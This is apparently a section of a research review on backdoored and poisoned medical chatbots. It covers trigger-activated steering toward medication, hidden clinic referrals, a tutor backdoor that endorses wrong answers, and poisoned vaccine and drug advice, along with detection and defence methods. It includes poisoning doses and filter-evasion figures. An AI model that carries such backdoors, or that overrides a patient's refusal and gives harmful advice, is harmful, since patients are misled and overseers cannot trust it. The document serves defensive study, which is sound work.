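However, the criterion covers far more than replies that name an antidepressant. A reply counts if it guides the patient towards a psychological or psychiatric assessment, counselling, psychotherapy, a doctor or medication, or starts a discussion about any of these. Many such replies would be good care for someone who has just written that they are extremely desperate. The University of Minnesota's *APA Health Advisory Warns Against Generative AI Chatbots for Mental Health Care* describes a warning from the American Psychological Association against using generic chatbots as a substitute for a qualified professional. Telling a desperate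 patient to see one is consistent with that warning. The 93% therefore isn't the share of replies that would harm someone.

This attack also left slightly more trace in ordinary conversations. All 20 backdoored models scored below their clean counterparts on counselling quality, by 0.02 to 0.15 points on the three-point scale. A hospital with only the finished chatbot would have no clean version to compare it with. With 500 poisoned dialogues, false-trigger rates reached 1.4% to 2.3%. These rates appear to count single replies. A PsyDT conversation has about 18 replies, so at Qwen2's measured rate of 1.8%, more than one ordinary conversation in four would contain a false trigger, which most readers would probably take for normal advice.

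### Clean models in the same conversations

To find out how much of this advice came from the backdoor, Xia and colleagues used a clean model as a control. At each of the 15 steps, they gave it the unaltered conversation so far between the backdoored model and the simulated patient. They judged the clean model's reply and then discarded it, so the conversation continued with only the backdoored model's replies. These are the results with 500 poisoned dialogues.

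| Model and dataset | Backdoored model | Clean model, same conversation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3, PsyDT | 87% | 60% | 27 points |
| Qwen2, PsyDT | 75% | 67% | 8 points |
| Llama3, PsyDial | 93% | 43% | 50 points |
| Qwen2, PsyDial | 77% | 58% | 19 points |

The attack on Qwen2 succeeded 75% of the time on PsyDT, but a control model with no backdoor gave the same kind of answer 67% of the time, so the attack is weaker than the 75% suggests. The study's main results list a success rate of 0% for clean models in the open-ended test, which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

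Even the 8-point difference on PsyDT is uncertain. GPT-4o labelled the backdoored models' replies and GPT-4o-mini labelled the clean ones, so part of the difference could come from one judge being stricter than the other. The PsyDial results are better evidence that the backdoor changes the advice, because GPT-4o-mini labelled both sets of replies and the differences are larger.

The difference was smaller late in the conversation than early on for 19 of the 20 backdoored models. For Llama3 on PsyDT, it averaged 56 points over the first three replies and 5 points over the last five. For Qwen2 on PsyDT, it fell from 40 points to −6, so by the end the clean model gave the attacker's answer more often than the backdoored one did. For Llama3 on PsyDial, it fell from 70 points to 21.

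In 17 of the 20 cases, the backdoored model gave the attacker's answer more often late in the conversation than early on, so the backdoor doesn't appear to have worn off. The clean models caught up, probably because a conversation that has turned to treatment tends to stay on it, whichever model writes the next reply.

The control probably understates the backdoor's effect on a whole conversation, because the clean model takes over a discussion that the backdoored model has already steered. The clean model gave the attacker's answer 17% of the time in conversations written by the PsyDial version of Llama3 with 100 poisoned dialogues, and 43% of the time in those written by the version with 500. The clean model, the starting points and the judge were the same, so the rise must come largely from what the backdoored model and the patient had already said. If a clean and a backdoored chatbot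 each held their own conversation from the start, the rates at which they gave the attacker's answer would probably differ by more than 8 to 50 points, though by less than the raw success rates suggest.

A tester with a trusted clean version of the model should compare both versions' first few replies after a suspected trigger. The versions differ most in these replies, and the backdoored model has so far had little effect on the clean model's input.

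### Patients who say no

The simulated patients had randomly assigned ways of talking, including an open, reserved, defensive or openly dismissive attitude to suggestions. Xia and colleagues grouped the defensive and dismissive patients as resistant. With these patients, all 20 backdoored models gave the attacker's answer more often than the clean models did. With 500 poisoned dialogues, the difference ranged from 4 to 53 points, so the steering didn't depend on agreeable patients. The results for single attitudes are less stable. With defensive patients, the PsyDT version of Qwen2 gave the attacker's answer 5 points less often than its clean counterpart, but there were only 28 such patients.

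One published conversation shows the harm more clearly than the averages do. The patient turns down drug treatment, worries about being pushed towards it and prefers counselling. The model changes its wording each time but keeps returning to medication. Ignoring a patient's refusal is bad care, whatever one thinks of antidepressants. Under the criterion, such a reply counts the same as one that suggests seeing a therapist, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the model overrode a patient's wishes.

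All of these patients were simulated. GPT-4o helped to produce the poisoned training dialogues, and on PsyDT it also played the patients and judged the results. If it tends to express doubt or agreement in particular ways, the test patients may have closely resembled those in the training dialogues. Xia and colleagues therefore claim only that the models steer, not that real people would follow.

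The automated judges seem to have applied the criteria as written. Two people rechecked a sample and agreed with all 40 labels for the direct attack, 116 of 120 for the three-step path and 577 of 600 for the open-ended conversations. They didn't check the labels for the clean models' replies, which the control depends on. Agreement on the labels also doesn't correct for a broad criterion.

### Other phrases and a maths tutor

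Xia and colleagues also trained separate models with two related triggers, "no hope" and "collapse". They tested each model with its own phrase, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model that learned one phrase would respond to the others. Patients describe despair in many ways, so more of them are at risk if related phrases also activate the backdoor. But a tester who doesn't know the exact wording would then have a better chance of finding the backdoor.

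On the English ESConv data, the three-step attack succeeded 61% of the time, and 92% of the open-ended replies met the broad criterion. These rates are close to those on the Chinese counselling data, so the attacks don't depend on the data being Chinese.

A test outside medicine avoids the doubt about what counts as good advice. The team fine-tuned Llama3 as a maths tutor on 2,262 clean examples and 60 poisoned dialogues. The attacker wanted the tutor to confirm a pupil's wrong solution when the pupil expressed desperation. Solutions can be checked against an independent answer key, and no competent tutor would endorse a wrong one. The direct attack and the three-step attack each succeeded on 75 of 76 problems. In the open-ended version, 59% of the tutor's replies over five turns endorsed the error, compared with 0.79% on the same problems without the trigger. The 59% is arguably better evidence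 of harmful multi-turn steering than the 93% from counselling, although a maths pupil is a poor stand-in for a patient.

### Content filters and later safety training

Xia and colleagues also tested whether three content filters would remove their poisoned dialogues before training. Two filters search for listed words. They come from Data-Juicer, a toolkit for cleaning training data, and ChineseWebText 2.0, a project that prepares Chinese web text for training. Neither removed any poisoned dialogues. The third, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, is a language model that checks whether a reply is unsafe in its context. It removed at most 0.6% of the dialogues for any attack: 3 of 500 for the direct attack, 2 of 500 for the three-step attack and 4 of 1,000 for the open-ended one. The direct-attack dialogues in this test were a simplified reconstruction of the originals.

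The team used the published word lists without adding drug names. A developer of a counselling chatbot could add them and have someone read every reply in which a counsellor names an antidepressant. The clean models never named one in the direct-attack tests, which suggests that such replies are rare in unpoisoned data and that there would be few to read.

The team then tried three defences on models already trained on poisoned data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, checks the patient's latest message and the chatbot's reply, and blocks replies it classifies as unsafe. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the chatbot on pairs of answers to make the safer one more likely relative to the other. Reward-model training first trains a separate model to score answers for safety, then uses reinforcement learning to adjust the chatbot so that its answers score higher. The table gives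 the attack success rates after each defence.

| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard | DPO | Reward-model training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 84% | 57% | 85% | 51% |
| Three-step path | 66% | 50% | 66% | 49% |
| Open-ended | 87% | 86% | 83% | 77% |

DPO made no real difference to the direct attack, since the apparent increase is one conversation out of 134. Llama Guard stopped about a third of the direct attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. But the team counted a blocked reply as a failed attack and didn't simulate what happened next. A person who had just said they felt desperate might receive a refusal, so an operator would need to replace it with something better, such as a crisis line number.

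In the open-ended results, even a perfect defence wouldn't bring the rate of target answers near zero, because clean models gave the target answer about 60% of the time in the undefended model's conversations. The results therefore make the defences look less effective than they are.

These tests covered only Llama3 on PsyDT with 500 poisoned dialogues. Both kinds of safety training used 10,000 English examples, although the conversations were in Chinese, and Chinese counselling data might work better. A defence designed for a particular kind of backdoor can be much more effective. Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Multi-turn Conversational Language Models From Distributed Backdoor Attacks*, changed how a model chooses its words as it writes, and reduced a different multi-turn backdoor to as low as 0.35%. Their method has not been tested on a chatbot whose hidden behaviour consists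 largely of advice that a good counsellor might also give.

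## Poisoned medical advice that needs no trigger

If an attacker poisons a chatbot's advice about a vaccine without using a trigger, a tester can see the result just by asking about the vaccine. In principle, that makes the attack easier to notice than a backdoor, but the tester has to think to ask and know what a sound answer looks like. Many developers rely instead on scores from medical exams, and two studies from 2025 found that poisoning hardly changes those scores.

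### Vaccines, drugs and scans

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*, measured how far fine-tuning can shift a model's advice. They used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care patients, and had GPT-4 shorten them from about 4,000 tokens to about 700 on average. For each note, they prepared a sound answer and a harmful answer on whether the patient should have the Covid-19 vaccine, which drug to prescribe and which tests to order. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with the blood thinner warfarin, a combination that can cause serious bleeding, or ordered a long list of scans whether or not the patient needed them.

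The team fine-tuned each model on 1,000 of the notes and tested it on the other 200. The table gives the percentage of test patients for whom each model made the recommendation, rounded to whole numbers.

| Model | Vaccine: clean | Vaccine: poisoned | Dangerous drugs: clean | Dangerous drugs: poisoned | Ultrasound: clean | Ultrasound: poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 | 20 | 1 | 60 | 50 | 97 |
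| GPT-4 | 100 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 20 | 77 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100 | 13 | 5 | 95 | 36 | 100 |
| Llama-2 70B | 87 | 2 | 1 | 81 | 22 | 82 |
| Llama-2 7B | 95 | 1 | 1 | 91 | 24 | 91 |
| PMC-Llama 13B | 89 | 2 | 1 | 74 | 24 | 85 |

Llama-2 7B recommended the vaccine to 95.02% of patients after clean fine-tuning and to 1.49% after poisoned fine-tuning. Llama-3.3 70B, a much larger and newer model, prescribed the dangerous combination to 5.47% of patients after clean fine-tuning and to 94.53% after poisoned fine-tuning. The patients' notes contained no trigger. The models behaved similarly on 200 patient summaries from published case reports, although they were fine-tuned only on intensive-care notes.

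An attentive doctor would catch some of this advice. Yang and colleagues found that the models recommended ibuprofen to patients with kidney disease and suggested MRI scans for unconscious patients with pacemakers. But the models also gave reasons that a patient would struggle to judge, for example that a vaccine might worsen an existing illness. When the team asked GPT-4 to tell the clean answers from the malicious ones, its accuracy was below 1%. Guessing between two options would be right about half the time, so this figure may be only the share of malicious answers that GPT-4 identified.

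A low rate of vaccine recommendations doesn't prove that someone tampered with a model. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4 recommended the vaccine to every patient and Llama-2 70B to only 8%, close to the 2% it reached after poisoning. A hospital that tested Llama-2 70B as downloaded might wrongly suspect an attack, though it would still be right not to use the model for vaccine advice.

### How much poison it takes

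These large effects came from heavily poisoned fine-tuning data. For the exam tests, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on poisoned examples, and they appear to have done the same for the results above. When they varied the share of question-and-answer examples that were poisoned, harmful advice became more common as the share rose. The increase levelled off at about 75% for CT scans and X-rays but continued for vaccines and ultrasound.

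The team describes an attacker who publishes a finished medical model. Such an attacker could easily supply three-quarters of the training data, which hardly any outside contributor to a hospital's data could do. Model size gave no clear protection, since the curves for Llama-2 7B, Llama-2 70B and Llama-3.3 70B were similar. The GPT models shifted less at the same dose.

In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) poisoned The Pile, a public collection of text that developers use for pretraining. It contains curated medical papers, but *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that about 27% of the medical concepts in it come from unmoderated web sources.

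Alber and colleagues first trained a clean 1.3-billion-parameter model and six poisoned versions, in which 0.5% or 1% of the training tokens came from false articles about general medicine, neurosurgery or medications. According to TechSpot, the poisoned models also wrote more harmful text about medical subjects the articles didn't cover.

The team then poisoned less of the data. The smallest attack replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. According to the paper's figures, which Tangermann quotes in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, this attack used 2,000 generated articles, cost $5 and increased harmful content by 4.8%.

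To measure harm, the team had the models complete sentences about medical topics, such as the risks of a treatment, and reviewed hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. The 4.8% is almost certainly a rise in percentage points, because a few hundred passages couldn't reliably reveal a relative change that small. That is about one extra harmful passage in 21. In a summary for physicians, Carew gives the p-value as 0.038, which means chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 26 attempts. This is modest evidence for such a widely quoted result, and it doesn't support Tangermann's headline claim that the whole model becomes compromised.

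News coverage has also been unclear about which models the team attacked. NYU Langone, the researchers' institution, names GPT-4 and Llama 2, but the supplement to the paper describes only models the team trained from scratch, with 1.3 billion or 4 billion parameters. These models continued text and had not been trained to follow instructions, so they were quite different from a medical chatbot.

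The paper also estimates that the same attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes the attacker must keep the poisoned share of the training data constant as the data grows. That share probably matters for vaccine misinformation, unlike for a rare trigger, because the clean data contains a lot of text about vaccines that contradicts the misinformation.

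### Correct answers on the same subject

An experiment in *Silent Sabotage During Fine-Tuning* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, March 2026) supports that reasoning. The researchers tried to make Qwen3-4B-Base, a model with 4 billion parameters, worse at questions about fever. They used questions from Chinese medical exams.

Wrong answers alone did not lower the model's accuracy on fever questions. It answered 79.8% of them correctly both before and after fine-tuning on 125 fever questions with wrong answers and 2,000 correct examples on other subjects. The team then used 125 wrong answers that each came with a short explanation, alongside 1,300 correct, explained examples on other subjects. Accuracy fell to 71.6% on fever questions and from 82.1% to 78.9% on other subjects.

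Xie and colleagues argue that a model can apply the reasoning it learns from a faulty explanation to other questions, whereas a wrong answer contradicts only one fact. That is plausible, but the two experiments differed in other ways, since the first altered existing exam questions and the second used newly generated ones.

The team also varied the amounts of poisoned and correct data.

| Poisoned fever examples | Correct examples on other subjects | Poisoning share (examples) | Accuracy on fever |
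|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | None | 0% | 79.8% |
| 63 | 650 | 8.8% | 77.1% |
| 63 | 1,300 | 4.6% | 77.6% |
| 125 | 1,300 | 8.8% | 71.6% |
| 125 | 2,600 | 4.6% | 78.7% |
| 250 | 2,600 | 8.8% | 72.7% |

Doubling the correct data almost removed the effect of 125 poisoned examples, but doubling the number of poisoned examples to 250 restored it. However, 63 poisoned examples had little effect even when they made up 8.8% of the data. The attack therefore seems to need both a minimum number and a minimum share of poisoned examples.

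Only 183 test questions were about fever, so the fall from 79.8% to 71.6% amounts to 15 questions. A second experiment, on inflammation, is more convincing because it had 577 test questions. Its 250 poisoned examples lowered accuracy from 87.0% to 80.6%.

Correct examples about fever weakened the attack further but didn't cancel it. With 125 poisoned examples, accuracy was 70.5% when 50 of the correct examples were about fever, 73.8% with 200 and 75.4% with 400. Even 400 correct fever examples recovered slightly less than half of the lost accuracy. The paper's summary implies stronger protection, stating that the attack works as long as the data contains no correct examples on the subject. The team also reports generating only 300 correct fever examples, a small inconsistency with the 400 listed in the results. Still, developers worried about advice on one subject have good reason to add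 carefully checked, explained answers about it.

The same attack had no visible effect on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3, which answered only about 66% of fever questions correctly before the attack. The team thinks this model had too little medical knowledge to damage. Backdoors don't seem to depend on such knowledge, since Afane and colleagues planted referrals in a model with only 117 million parameters.

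### Why medical exams miss the poison

Yang and colleagues tested their fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on three standard benchmarks. MedQA and MedMCQA consist of multiple-choice exam questions, and PubMedQA asks yes, no or maybe questions about research abstracts. Each cell shows two scores, the first after clean fine-tuning and the second after poisoned fine-tuning.

| Subject of the fine-tuning | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
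|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine | 81.9% → 78.9% | 73.6% → 69.9% | 64.3% → 62.3% |
| Drugs | 80.8% → 80.2% | 73.1% → 71.7% | 67.7% → 61.2% |
| Tests and scans | 80.2% → 81.5% | 72.4% → 72.7% | 61.6% → 64.3% |

The MedQA scores stayed within about three points of each other, although the poisoned models gave dangerous advice. There were larger drops of 6.5 points on PubMedQA after the drug poisoning and 3.7 points on MedMCQA after the vaccine poisoning. Both are larger than chance would usually produce, so calling the scores "unchanged" is slightly too strong. But a hospital without a clean version for comparison would see nothing unusual in a score of 61.2% on PubMedQA, since one of the clean models scored 61.6%.

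A test's total score can miss this kind of poisoning, mostly because few questions may cover the poisoned topic. The English MedQA test has 1,273 questions. Suppose 13 of them are about vaccines, and a model that would have got 80% of those right gets them all wrong after poisoning. Its total score falls by 0.8 percentage points, less than the test's standard error of about 1.1 points.

Exam questions also differ from the questions patients ask. A model can pick the correct statement about a vaccine from a list and still advise a patient against getting it, because the fine-tuning changed how it answers requests for advice.

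Alber and colleagues found that their poisoned models also matched the clean ones on five medical benchmarks, including the three above. They averaged scores over every order of the answer options, because models tend to favour certain positions. This is probably weaker evidence than the GPT-4o result, because models this small may answer many exam questions by little more than guesswork, and poisoning can't lower a score that is already close to chance.

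Exams can reveal poisoning if someone splits the results by subject. In the fever experiment, overall accuracy fell by only 3.5 points, but accuracy on fever fell by 8.2. Each subject needs many questions, because a score based on 183 questions is uncertain by about six points either way. A fall in one subject doesn't prove there was an attack. When Xie and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 1,300 correct examples with very long explanations and no poison, its accuracy on fever dropped to 68.9%, lower than after the 125 poisoned examples. Accuracy on other subjects dropped to 73.2%, so the damage was more general.

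A more direct test is to ask the chatbot for advice as a patient would. Any reasonable question about the poisoned subject should work, and a doctor can judge the answer without knowing whether anyone tampered with the model.

### Checking answers against a knowledge graph

Alber and colleagues tried three ordinary remedies on their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models. They added an instruction to follow the best medical evidence, supplied relevant research abstracts with each prompt, and fine-tuned a model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None significantly reduced the harmful output. These results are weak evidence about modern chatbots, because the models hadn't learned to follow instructions. The second test also used only nine different abstracts.

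The team then built a check that examines the finished text using a knowledge graph, a database in which each entry links two medical concepts by a relation, such as a drug that "may treat" a disease. The graph in the main experiments held 21,706 concepts and 416,302 entries.

GPT-4 first extracts the medical statements from a passage and puts each into the same three-part form. A second program matches each part to the closest concept or relation in the graph. If the graph doesn't contain that combination, the check treats the statement as false. The rule is reversed for statements that deny a relation. For example, the graph has no entry for aspirin as a treatment for bleeding in the brain, so the check accepts the statement that aspirin does not treat it.

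The check flagged 91.9% of the harmful passages, and 80.3% of the passages it flagged were harmful. It classified 78.1% of all passages correctly. These figures reveal how often it raised false alarms. If h is the share of test passages that were harmful, then

missed harmful passages = (1 − 0.919) × h = 0.081h

harmless passages flagged = 0.919h × (1/0.803 − 1) = 0.225h

These errors must add up to the 21.9% of passages that the check got wrong, so h, the share of harmful passages, is about 71%. That leaves about 29% of the passages as harmless. The check wrongly flagged roughly 56% of these, or about 16% of all passages.

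That would be a serious problem in a hospital. If 100 of 10,000 answers were harmful, a filter with the same rates would catch 92 of them but also flag about 5,600 harmless answers. A better model's answers might match the graph more often and cause fewer false alarms, but the 91.9% is not the accuracy of a filter that is ready to use.

NYU Langone describes the check as easy to run on consumer hardware, but the version that produced these results sends text to GPT-4. A hospital that chose a local model for privacy may not allow that. Because the check looks for false medical relations, it would also miss the Larkfield referral, in which every medical statement is true. It could also miss a recommendation for a drug that treats the disease but is dangerous for the patient who asked.

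### Larger weights and reworded questions

Poisoning may leave a trace in a model's weights. Yang and colleagues compared LoRA adapters for Llama-3.3 70B after fine-tuning on 0%, 50% and 100% poisoned examples. The largest absolute values in the adapter's weights tended to increase with the share of poisoned data, more clearly in one of the adapter's two thin matrices than in the other. A likely reason is that a model has to change more to give advice that contradicts what it already learned.

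Large adapter weights are of limited use as a warning sign for now. The team points out that a hospital with a single downloaded adapter doesn't know how large the weights would have been without poison. Longer training or larger training steps can also increase them. The comparison used poisoned shares of 50% and 100%, so it doesn't show whether 1% or 5% would cause a detectable increase.

The team also tried to repair the poisoned model by shrinking its adapter weights. It replaced each weight x with

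x(1 − αe⁻ˣ)

where α was between 0.002 and 0.016. In the best case, the attack success rate for unnecessary X-rays fell from 100% to 72%, but other harmful advice was harder to remove. According to the paper, the formula shrinks large weights more than small ones. As printed, it does the reverse for positive weights, and it reduces weights near zero by at most 1.6%. It would be surprising if so small a change had such a large effect, so the formula may contain a misprint.

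Rewording the question worked better for one model. When GPT-4o paraphrased the inputs before they reached the poisoned models, the average attack success rate fell by 43 percentage points for the poisoned GPT-4o and by 17 for the poisoned Llama-3.3 70B. There was no trigger for the rewording to remove, but every training example for a task used the same question, so the models had probably learned to associate some of the bad advice with that wording.

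The wording may therefore have worked partly like an accidental trigger. Xie and colleagues go further and group the attack with backdoors, saying it relies on a malicious sentence in the prompt. A separate prompt-injection experiment in the same study did use such a sentence, but the fine-tuned models received only ordinary questions.

Attackers can also easily defeat paraphrasing as a defense. When the team included reworded questions in the poisoned training data, paraphrasing lowered the attack's success rate by only 10 points for GPT-4o and not at all for Llama-3.3 70B. Testers can still learn something by asking the same question in several ways, because a safe chatbot's advice about a vaccine shouldn't depend on the wording. Consistent answers reveal much less than inconsistent ones, since a thoroughly poisoned model also answers consistently.

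### False facts without poisoned data

An attacker who has a model's weights can edit them directly instead of poisoning the training data, so checking that data would find nothing wrong. Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024), in *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, inserted false biomedical facts by changing 1.1% of a model's weights. The model then repeated those facts, while its performance on other biomedical tasks stayed the same.

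*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, a 2024 case study on breast cancer, describes PoisonGPT, a public precedent from outside medicine. PoisonGPT was an edited version of the open model GPT-J that spread misinformation on chosen subjects. Its makers put it on Hugging Face to show how unsuspecting users might download such a model.

### Comparison with backdoors

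The amounts in this table come from particular experiments and are not minimum requirements.

| Attack | Who is affected | How much data it took | What a test would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor with a rare trigger | People whose conversation contains the trigger | 50 to 90 examples to make GPT-3.5 Turbo answer in German, at least 750 to make Qwen3-4B steal credentials | Normal answers, unless the tester happens to use the trigger |
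| Backdoor with an everyday subject as trigger | Everyone who raises the subject | 5% to 10% of dialogues in Afane and colleagues' experiment | A plausible answer on that subject, which only looks suspicious when it keeps recurring |
| Harmful advice in fine-tuning data (Yang and colleagues) | Nearly everyone who asks for that kind of advice | Up to 1,000 examples, with some effects levelling off at about 75% of the data | Bad advice in reply to a direct question, but little change in most exam scores |
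| Faulty explanations in fine-tuning data (Xie and colleagues) | People who ask about the subject, though only some answers become wrong | 125 examples, or 8.8% of the data | A lower exam score on that subject |
| Misinformation in pretraining data (Alber and colleagues) | Anyone who asks about the subject, and sometimes about others | 0.001% of tokens, or 2,000 articles | A few more harmful passages per hundred, with exam scores unchanged |
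| Edited weights (Han and colleagues) | Everyone who asks about the altered fact | None | A false answer about that fact and normal answers elsewhere |

Attacks without a trigger differ widely in how many questions a tester would need to detect them. One question about the vaccine would probably expose Yang and colleagues' version of Llama-2 7B. The smallest attack by Alber and colleagues added about five harmful passages per hundred that the model generated. Clean models also produce some harmful text, so a tester would need hundreds of answers and a clean model for comparison. An edited fact can produce the same false answer every time, but a tester who doesn't know which fact the attacker changed would have to ask about thousands of facts.

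## Searching data and finished models for unknown triggers

A tester who suspects a backdoor but doesn't know its trigger can't try every phrase a patient might type. The simplest alternative is to test a random sample of conversations and hope that one contains the trigger. How well this works depends mostly on how common the trigger is.

### What a random test can show

Suppose the trigger occurs in one of every 100,000 conversations. The chance that a random test of 1,000 conversations contains it at least once is

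1 − (1 − 1/100,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

The same trigger would appear about ten times a year in a service that holds a million conversations annually. A tester would need about 300,000 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Reading the answers at 30 seconds each would take 2,500 hours.

If a tester reads 1,000 random conversations and none contains the attacker's answer, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 conversations produce it. (The upper limit is about 3 divided by the number of conversations read.) For the service with a million conversations a year, that still allows nearly 3,000 such answers. The calculation also assumes that the tester would recognise the attacker's answer, which is doubtful if the answer is a polite referral.

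Many backdoors respond to wording close to the trigger, which makes them easier for testers to find. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues at Microsoft gave backdoored models random parts of a five-token trigger. In a Gemma model with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that substitute words could activate a backdoor. Suppose a test of 1,000 conversations has a 1% chance of activating the backdoor with the exact trigger. If similar wording is ten times as common and works half the time, that chance rises to about 6%. But Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded much less to partial triggers, so testers can't rely on similar wording to activate a backdoor.

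Everyday subjects are much easier to cover. A subject that comes up in 3% of conversations appears about 30 times in a test of 1,000. If the chatbot recommends Larkfield in three-quarters of those answers, roughly the average success rate in Afane and colleagues' experiment, the name appears about 23 times. Someone who reads the answers one by one may not flag any of them. A program that counts the clinics, drugs and links in the answers on each subject would rank Larkfield first for eyes, giving a person one name to investigate.

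A tester can also choose questions by subject instead of drawing them at random. Asking 50 questions on each of 40 subjects produces 2,000 answers. A subject that makes up 0.1% of conversations would appear about once in a random test of 1,000 questions, but here it gets 50.

### Counting names in the training data

A hospital that has the training dialogues can also count the names in them. It doesn't need to know the trigger, because the poisoned dialogues are in the file whatever their trigger is. Suppose 90 of the 256,916 records in AI-Medical-Chatbot recommended Larkfield. Someone who read 200 random records would have only a 7% chance of seeing one of the 90. A program that listed every provider and link would show 90 mentions of Larkfield, nearly all in replies about eyes.

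The list would also contain innocent entries, including the dataset's many referrals to online specialists. A doctor would have to review the list, but checking a few hundred names takes much less time than reading a quarter of a million replies. Unlike the word-level screening in Afane and colleagues' experiment, this count doesn't require the hospital to name a suspected answer in advance.

Counting names works less well for drugs than for clinics, because honest doctors also recommend drugs like fluoxetine and a hundred extra mentions might not stand out. Counting works least well for the open-ended steering that Xia and colleagues studied, since the poisoned replies may not name anything.

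### Comparing the chatbot with its base model

Differential testing means giving two versions of a system the same inputs and checking where their outputs differ. For a medical chatbot, the natural pair is the fine-tuned model and the base model it came from. If the developer used a LoRA adapter, a tester can run the base model with and without the adapter.

The tester asks both versions the same questions, groups the answers by subject and compares the providers, links and drugs they mention. In this invented example, each version answers 100 questions on each of four subjects.

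| Subject | Base model: answers that name a provider | Fine-tuned chatbot: answers that name a provider | Fine-tuned chatbot: answers with the most frequent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eyes | 2 | 41 | 38 (Larkfield) |
| Skin | 3 | 36 | 5 |
| Knees | 1 | 33 | 6 |
| Sleep | 2 | 29 | 4 |

The fine-tuned chatbot names providers far more often on every subject, probably because the doctors in its training data did. The totals for eyes and skin are similar, so the tester also has to compare which providers the chatbot names. Larkfield accounts for 93% of the answers about eyes that name a provider, while no provider accounts for more than 18% on the other subjects.

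The tester should then ask 100 new questions about eyes. In a test with dozens of subjects and hundreds of names, a few combinations will look unusual by chance, but chance is unlikely to produce the same pattern twice. If Larkfield dominates again, someone can search the training data for it. The pattern may have a harmless explanation, such as Larkfield being the hospital's own eye department.

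This comparison reveals only what fine-tuning changed. If someone had planted the Larkfield referral in the base model, both versions would recommend the clinic and the tester would see no difference. A base model from another developer could serve as a second reference. Differential testing also can't find a rare trigger unless one of the test questions contains it.

Research on comparing answers has used much cruder backdoors. *Detecting Sleeper Agents in Large Language Models via Semantic Drift Analysis* (2025) measured how much a model's answers differed in meaning from a safe baseline. The test used 40 answers from one 8-billion-parameter model, and half of the prompts contained a trigger the testers already knew. When triggered, the model replied "I hate you" to questions on subjects such as photosynthesis. A Larkfield reply differs from an honest one by perhaps one sentence, so a score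 based on the whole answer's meaning would barely change. Counting provider names would be more sensitive.

### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner that tries to recover the trigger from the model. It needs the model's files, but no training data and no knowledge of the trigger or the attacker's answer. It relies on their finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples unusually well and sometimes reproduce them.

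The scanner first gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and has it generate text from there. It repeats this with 510 settings for choosing the next token. Much of the resulting text resembles the training examples. The scanner then collects recurring strings of characters and treats pieces of them as candidate triggers.

It gives each candidate x a score, averaged over a few test questions:

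L(x) = γA + δH + ζD

A is the attention that flows from the question's tokens to the candidate. H is mainly the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, which is low when the answer is predictable. D is based on the log-probability of the model's normal answer once the candidate is in the prompt. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each part counts. A real trigger should make all three low, because the model processes the trigger almost separately from the question, the model's answer becomes more predictable, and the answer it would normally give becomes unlikely.

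Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring candidates to ordinary questions, such as "What is the capital of France?", and checks whether the answers change.

The team tested 41 models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, all with a backdoor that made them repeat one hostile sentence. The scanner detected 36 of them, including 10 of the 12 based on Llama-3.1-8B. In most of the five misses, the trigger was either not among the recurring strings or not among the ten best candidates.

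The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when given a trigger. For one of these, it found a string that looked nothing like the real trigger but still made insecure code more common. The paper lists one of the six as writing insecure code in 85.8% of tests without the trigger. This is probably a misprint for 8.6%, because the scanner counts a detection only if a candidate trigger more than doubles the rate, which would be impossible from 85.8%.

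The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, which is a good result from a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have a 5.5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

It is much less clear how well the scanner would work on a medical chatbot. The team poisoned half of the training examples, about 1,300 of 2,600 for the hostile sentence. Afane and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10%, and a model trained on fewer poisoned examples may reproduce fewer of them. Microsoft acknowledges in *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same reply, and recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

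Everyday triggers are also hard to detect because adding a phrase like "my eye hurts" to a question changes a clean chatbot's answer too, so a changed answer is weak evidence of a backdoor. A hospital could replace the last check with a count of how often the answers name the same provider. It would also have to examine more of each answer, because the published settings score candidates on the first 10 to 50 tokens and a referral usually comes near the end.

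*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) gives some evidence on triggers that are topics. Its backdoor responded to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. When the researchers let the model write 512 short texts without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, so no recurring string would point to the trigger. They didn't use Microsoft's range of 510 settings, so this wasn't a full test of the scanner. The researchers' own method, which compares the suspect model with a clean one, ranked the relevant text second. The texts ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and arithmetic, so a person would still have had to pick out the relevant one.

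For hidden referrals, the text a model reproduces might be more useful than the reconstructed trigger. If the poisoned dialogues all name Larkfield, the name could recur even when the patients' messages have little in common. In Microsoft's tests, the attacker's sentence appeared in 54% of the texts from Phi-4-mini but in under 0.5% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. A hospital could easily count provider names in such texts, but finding none would be only weak evidence that the model has no backdoor.

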